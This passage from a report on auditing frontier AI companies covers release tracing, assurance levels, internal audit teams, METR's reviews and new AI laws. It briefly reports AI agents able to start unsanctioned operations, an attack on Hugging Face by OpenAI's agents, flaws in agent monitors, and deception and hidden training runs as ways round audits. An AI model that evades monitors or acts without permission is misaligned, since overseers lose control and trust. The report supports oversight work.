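| Configuration drift | The auditor tests one set-up, but users get another | Yes, because a trace checks the live system, but the finding soon goes out of date |
| Unsafe combinations | Each part passes its own test, but the parts are dangerous together | Partly, if the auditor follows the assembled system |
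| Boundary mismatch | The public service is secure, but the files behind it are not | Rarely, because following a product may not lead the auditor to the weak point |

The last error could be the most serious. If thieves copy a model's weights, the numbers set during training, they can run the model without the company's filters, however well those filters work on the public service. Brundage and colleagues cite thefts of research secrets from at least two leading AI companies.

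They therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, through its models and systems, computing hardware and governance. Hardware matters partly because large computing jobs can reveal models that the company hasn't mentioned. Governance includes who can stop a launch and whether staff feel pressure to cut corners.

The objection is convincing against a favourable verdict, because a clean trace of one release shows almost nothing about the security of the weights or about a model that the company uses only internally. It has less force against an unfavourable finding. If a company broke its own rules by launching a model before resolving a safety objection, that failure is real even if everything else is in order.

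### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, used from outside with safety filters on and off; some internal documents | Differences between documents and practice; undisclosed systems | $300,000 to $600,000 |
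| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the system's inner workings; samples of training logs; decision records; interviews across the company | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant staff; continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
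| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across the company; hardware checks; unannounced inspections by independent teams | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, they considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect secrets. They guessed that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for models no more than about a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

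An AAL-1 auditor relies mostly on the company's own account of how it works. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, repeats some of the company's tests, and checks that the model under audit is the one the public uses. One sample conclusion for AAL-2 is that the auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure for one deployment. That is close to a trace of a release, so a company-wide audit at this level may already include one.

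### Combining traces with a company-wide review

An auditor reviewing a whole company can make the opposite mistake of reading every policy and interviewing every executive without finding out whether anybody follows the rules. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that suffered a huge data breach in 2017. Equifax had a risk register and written incident procedures, but attackers got in through a known software weakness that it had not fixed.

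Each method can make up for some of the other's weakness. The auditor would begin with a company-wide list of models, products and internal uses, and check it against records of computing use. Suppose a developer's chips ran for a total of 100 million hours last quarter, and its listed training runs and services account for 93 million of them. The other 7 million hours might have gone to small experiments, failed runs or a large unlisted model. Brundage and colleagues caution that this accounting is technically difficult, and that auditors at the lower levels will probably have to take some of the company's figures on trust.

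The auditor would then choose what to trace from the completed list. A sensible set might include a recent release, a version made for one large customer, an internal agent and an incident. Together, these would test launch approval, access to the weights, monitoring and incident response.

The auditor would still need to investigate some questions separately. A small set of traces can't show that the company has enough security staff, or that the board would give up revenue to delay a dangerous launch. To test security, the auditor might hire specialists to attack the company's systems, with the company's permission.

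### The company's own auditors

Much of this work could fall to an internal audit team, whose members work for the company but report to its board. Gomez and colleagues divide the work into three layers:

- **Model:** whether tests reveal dangerous abilities and whether safeguards block them. This gives the most direct evidence, but it costs the most and goes out of date fastest.
- **System:** whether access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response work in practice. These findings last longer, but don't show how dangerous the model is.
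- **Governance:** whether the right people make decisions with the right information. This is the cheapest layer and changes least, but good procedures can hide poor technical work.

Their sample audit plan gives 100 days of work to tests of a model's hacking ability, 100 to the filters, and 80 to incident response. A team of five could finish each in about a month. But the plan treats the three as separate subjects, so the auditors could find each one satisfactory and miss a poor connection between them. For example, the filter might raise an alert that the incident team never receives. Tracing one flagged request would take the auditors through all three.

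Gomez and colleagues compare an internal team, an outside firm and a mixture of both, and favour an internal chief auditor who can bring in outside specialists. The chief auditor can keep the most sensitive material inside the company, and the specialists add skill and some credibility. Gomez and colleagues also suggest short reviews of six to eight weeks for unexpected problems.

The paper carefully compares options but does not test them. It cites no developer that has tried the full arrangement, and it reports little evidence that outside assurance yet covers how these companies are run.

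### What outside reviewers have examined

By late 2026, METR had published several kinds of review. In some, it examined a company's written argument that its models were safe enough. In October 2025, it reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025), and Anthropic shared an unredacted version with it. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits at AAL-1. METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026.

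A review by METR (2026), published in May, shows the value of tracing a claim back to its evidence, even when the reviewer agrees with it. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, based partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", and that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much about the risk. METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but because of other evidence, including its own tests.

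METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers whole companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and answered questions about how they used AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small operations without human knowledge or permission, but could not make those operations very hard to stop.

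This went further than testing one product, and the companies had no right to approve the public report. But they decided which of their secrets METR could publish, and any of them could have dropped out without the public knowing. METR also says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Readers therefore can't treat a lack of criticism of a company as evidence that it did well.

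METR has since listed a second exercise, from August to October 2026, and an assessment of how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic. It has also found weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their agents.

The closest thing to a trace was an investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. The investigation used $400,000 worth of AI processing, which OpenAI paid for, according to Stan's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). That amount is within the estimated price range of an entire AAL-1 audit.

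The investigators traced only part of the incident. Redwood Research says their scope was 26 June to 13 July, while Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Either way, the account of what happened after 13 July comes from OpenAI's own report. A full trace would also cover how OpenAI noticed the attack, who decided what to do, and whether the repairs worked.

Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues say that developers fixed some of the problems the institutes found. None of these published reviews appears to follow one live system from its data and approval through daily use to its failures. Anthropic has said that it will work towards regular outside review of its risk reports. But the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the trust that can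 request a review had not done so for the August 2026 report.

### What the law requires

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and protect them from theft. Article 92 lets the EU's AI Office evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. These powers would help an auditor trace a release, but the Act doesn't require a regular independent audit of the whole company.

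Most leading developers have also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice. The code calls for outside evaluation of a model in many cases, but makes exceptions, for example when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. Gomez and colleagues point to another commitment, under which a company must make someone responsible for checking that it manages serious risks adequately and for reporting the results to the board. The company may give this job to internal auditors.

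California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which gives an auditor specific promises to trace. When these developers release a new model, they must also say how far outsiders took part in assessing its risks. They must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The law doesn't require an outside audit. California is still working out how to apply it, and in *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect the state's choices to affect AI policy elsewhere.

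States have also begun to prepare for outside audits. Stan reports that California's legislature passed SB 813 in 2026 to certify independent verifiers of AI by 2028. Certifying verifiers doesn't by itself oblige a developer to hire one. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, predicts that auditors will check safety procedures and legal compliance much as accounting firms check a company's books.

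Federal arrangements are voluntary so far. Under an executive order of June 2026, the government can review powerful models for up to 30 days before launch. By early August it had completed the rules for these reviews but had not disclosed them, according to Fortune (2026). Thirty days might be enough for an AAL-1 audit, but an AAL-2 audit takes months.

In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX each promised the White House to hire an outside auditor and form an internal safety-monitoring team by the end of the year. Each also promised to have minimum standards for its technical safety controls by the end of January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

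Members of Congress have proposed going further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, without overriding stronger state laws:

- The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
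- The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause.

Evaluators inside a company could follow a release as it happens and see objections that might be left out of the final meeting minutes. They could also examine models that the company never releases. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Evaluators who spend years working beside the same engineers may also become reluctant to criticise them.

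### Secrets, conversations and shared duties

Developers have good reasons not to give auditors access to everything. Leaked weights could give criminals a dangerous model, and a detailed description of a safeguard could help someone defeat it. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving each auditor only the access their task requires. Generalists could read policies and minutes through ordinary company systems, while specialists could examine weights or attack records in a secure room, on computers that prevent copying.

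Access can also have a time limit. OpenAI let Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examine the private written reasoning of two models for a fixed period and at a limited rate. Brundage and colleagues add that the company shouldn't be able to watch the auditor's tests, since it could then prepare its models for them. Technology exists that hides the company's and the auditor's secrets from each other, but by January 2026 its developers had tried it only on small systems that weren't in public use.

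If the company still refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor draw an unfavourable conclusion from the refusal, as financial auditors may do.

Tracing also raises a privacy problem, because the users in the records haven't agreed to the audit. An auditor can often trace a safeguard with test accounts and counts of blocked requests, without reading anyone's conversations. When the auditor needs real conversations, software can first search them and remove names, so the auditor reads only a small sample.

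In a sample finding from Gomez and colleagues, a company routinely deleted conversations and so lost the context of an incident before anyone investigated it. One remedy they mention is keeping flagged conversations longer, for example for 90 days. This is much less intrusive than keeping every conversation, but it won't help with failures nobody flagged.

A developer's audit also can't cover everything a customer does with the model. Suppose the hospital group's booking agent runs on a general-purpose model and starts missing urgent appointments the day after the developer updates that model. The hospital group can show the auditor the agent's instructions, permissions and run logs, but only the developer can show what changed in the model and whether anyone tested the change. If the hospital group changed its own instructions on the same day, the auditor may need both sets of records to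 identify the cause.

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on those models enough information to understand their abilities and limits. This information may not include the records an auditor needs after a failure. The hospital group should therefore negotiate for a named contact who can answer an auditor's questions, as well as for notice of updates. The group remains responsible for testing the agent on its own appointments, because the developer has probably never seen its booking system.
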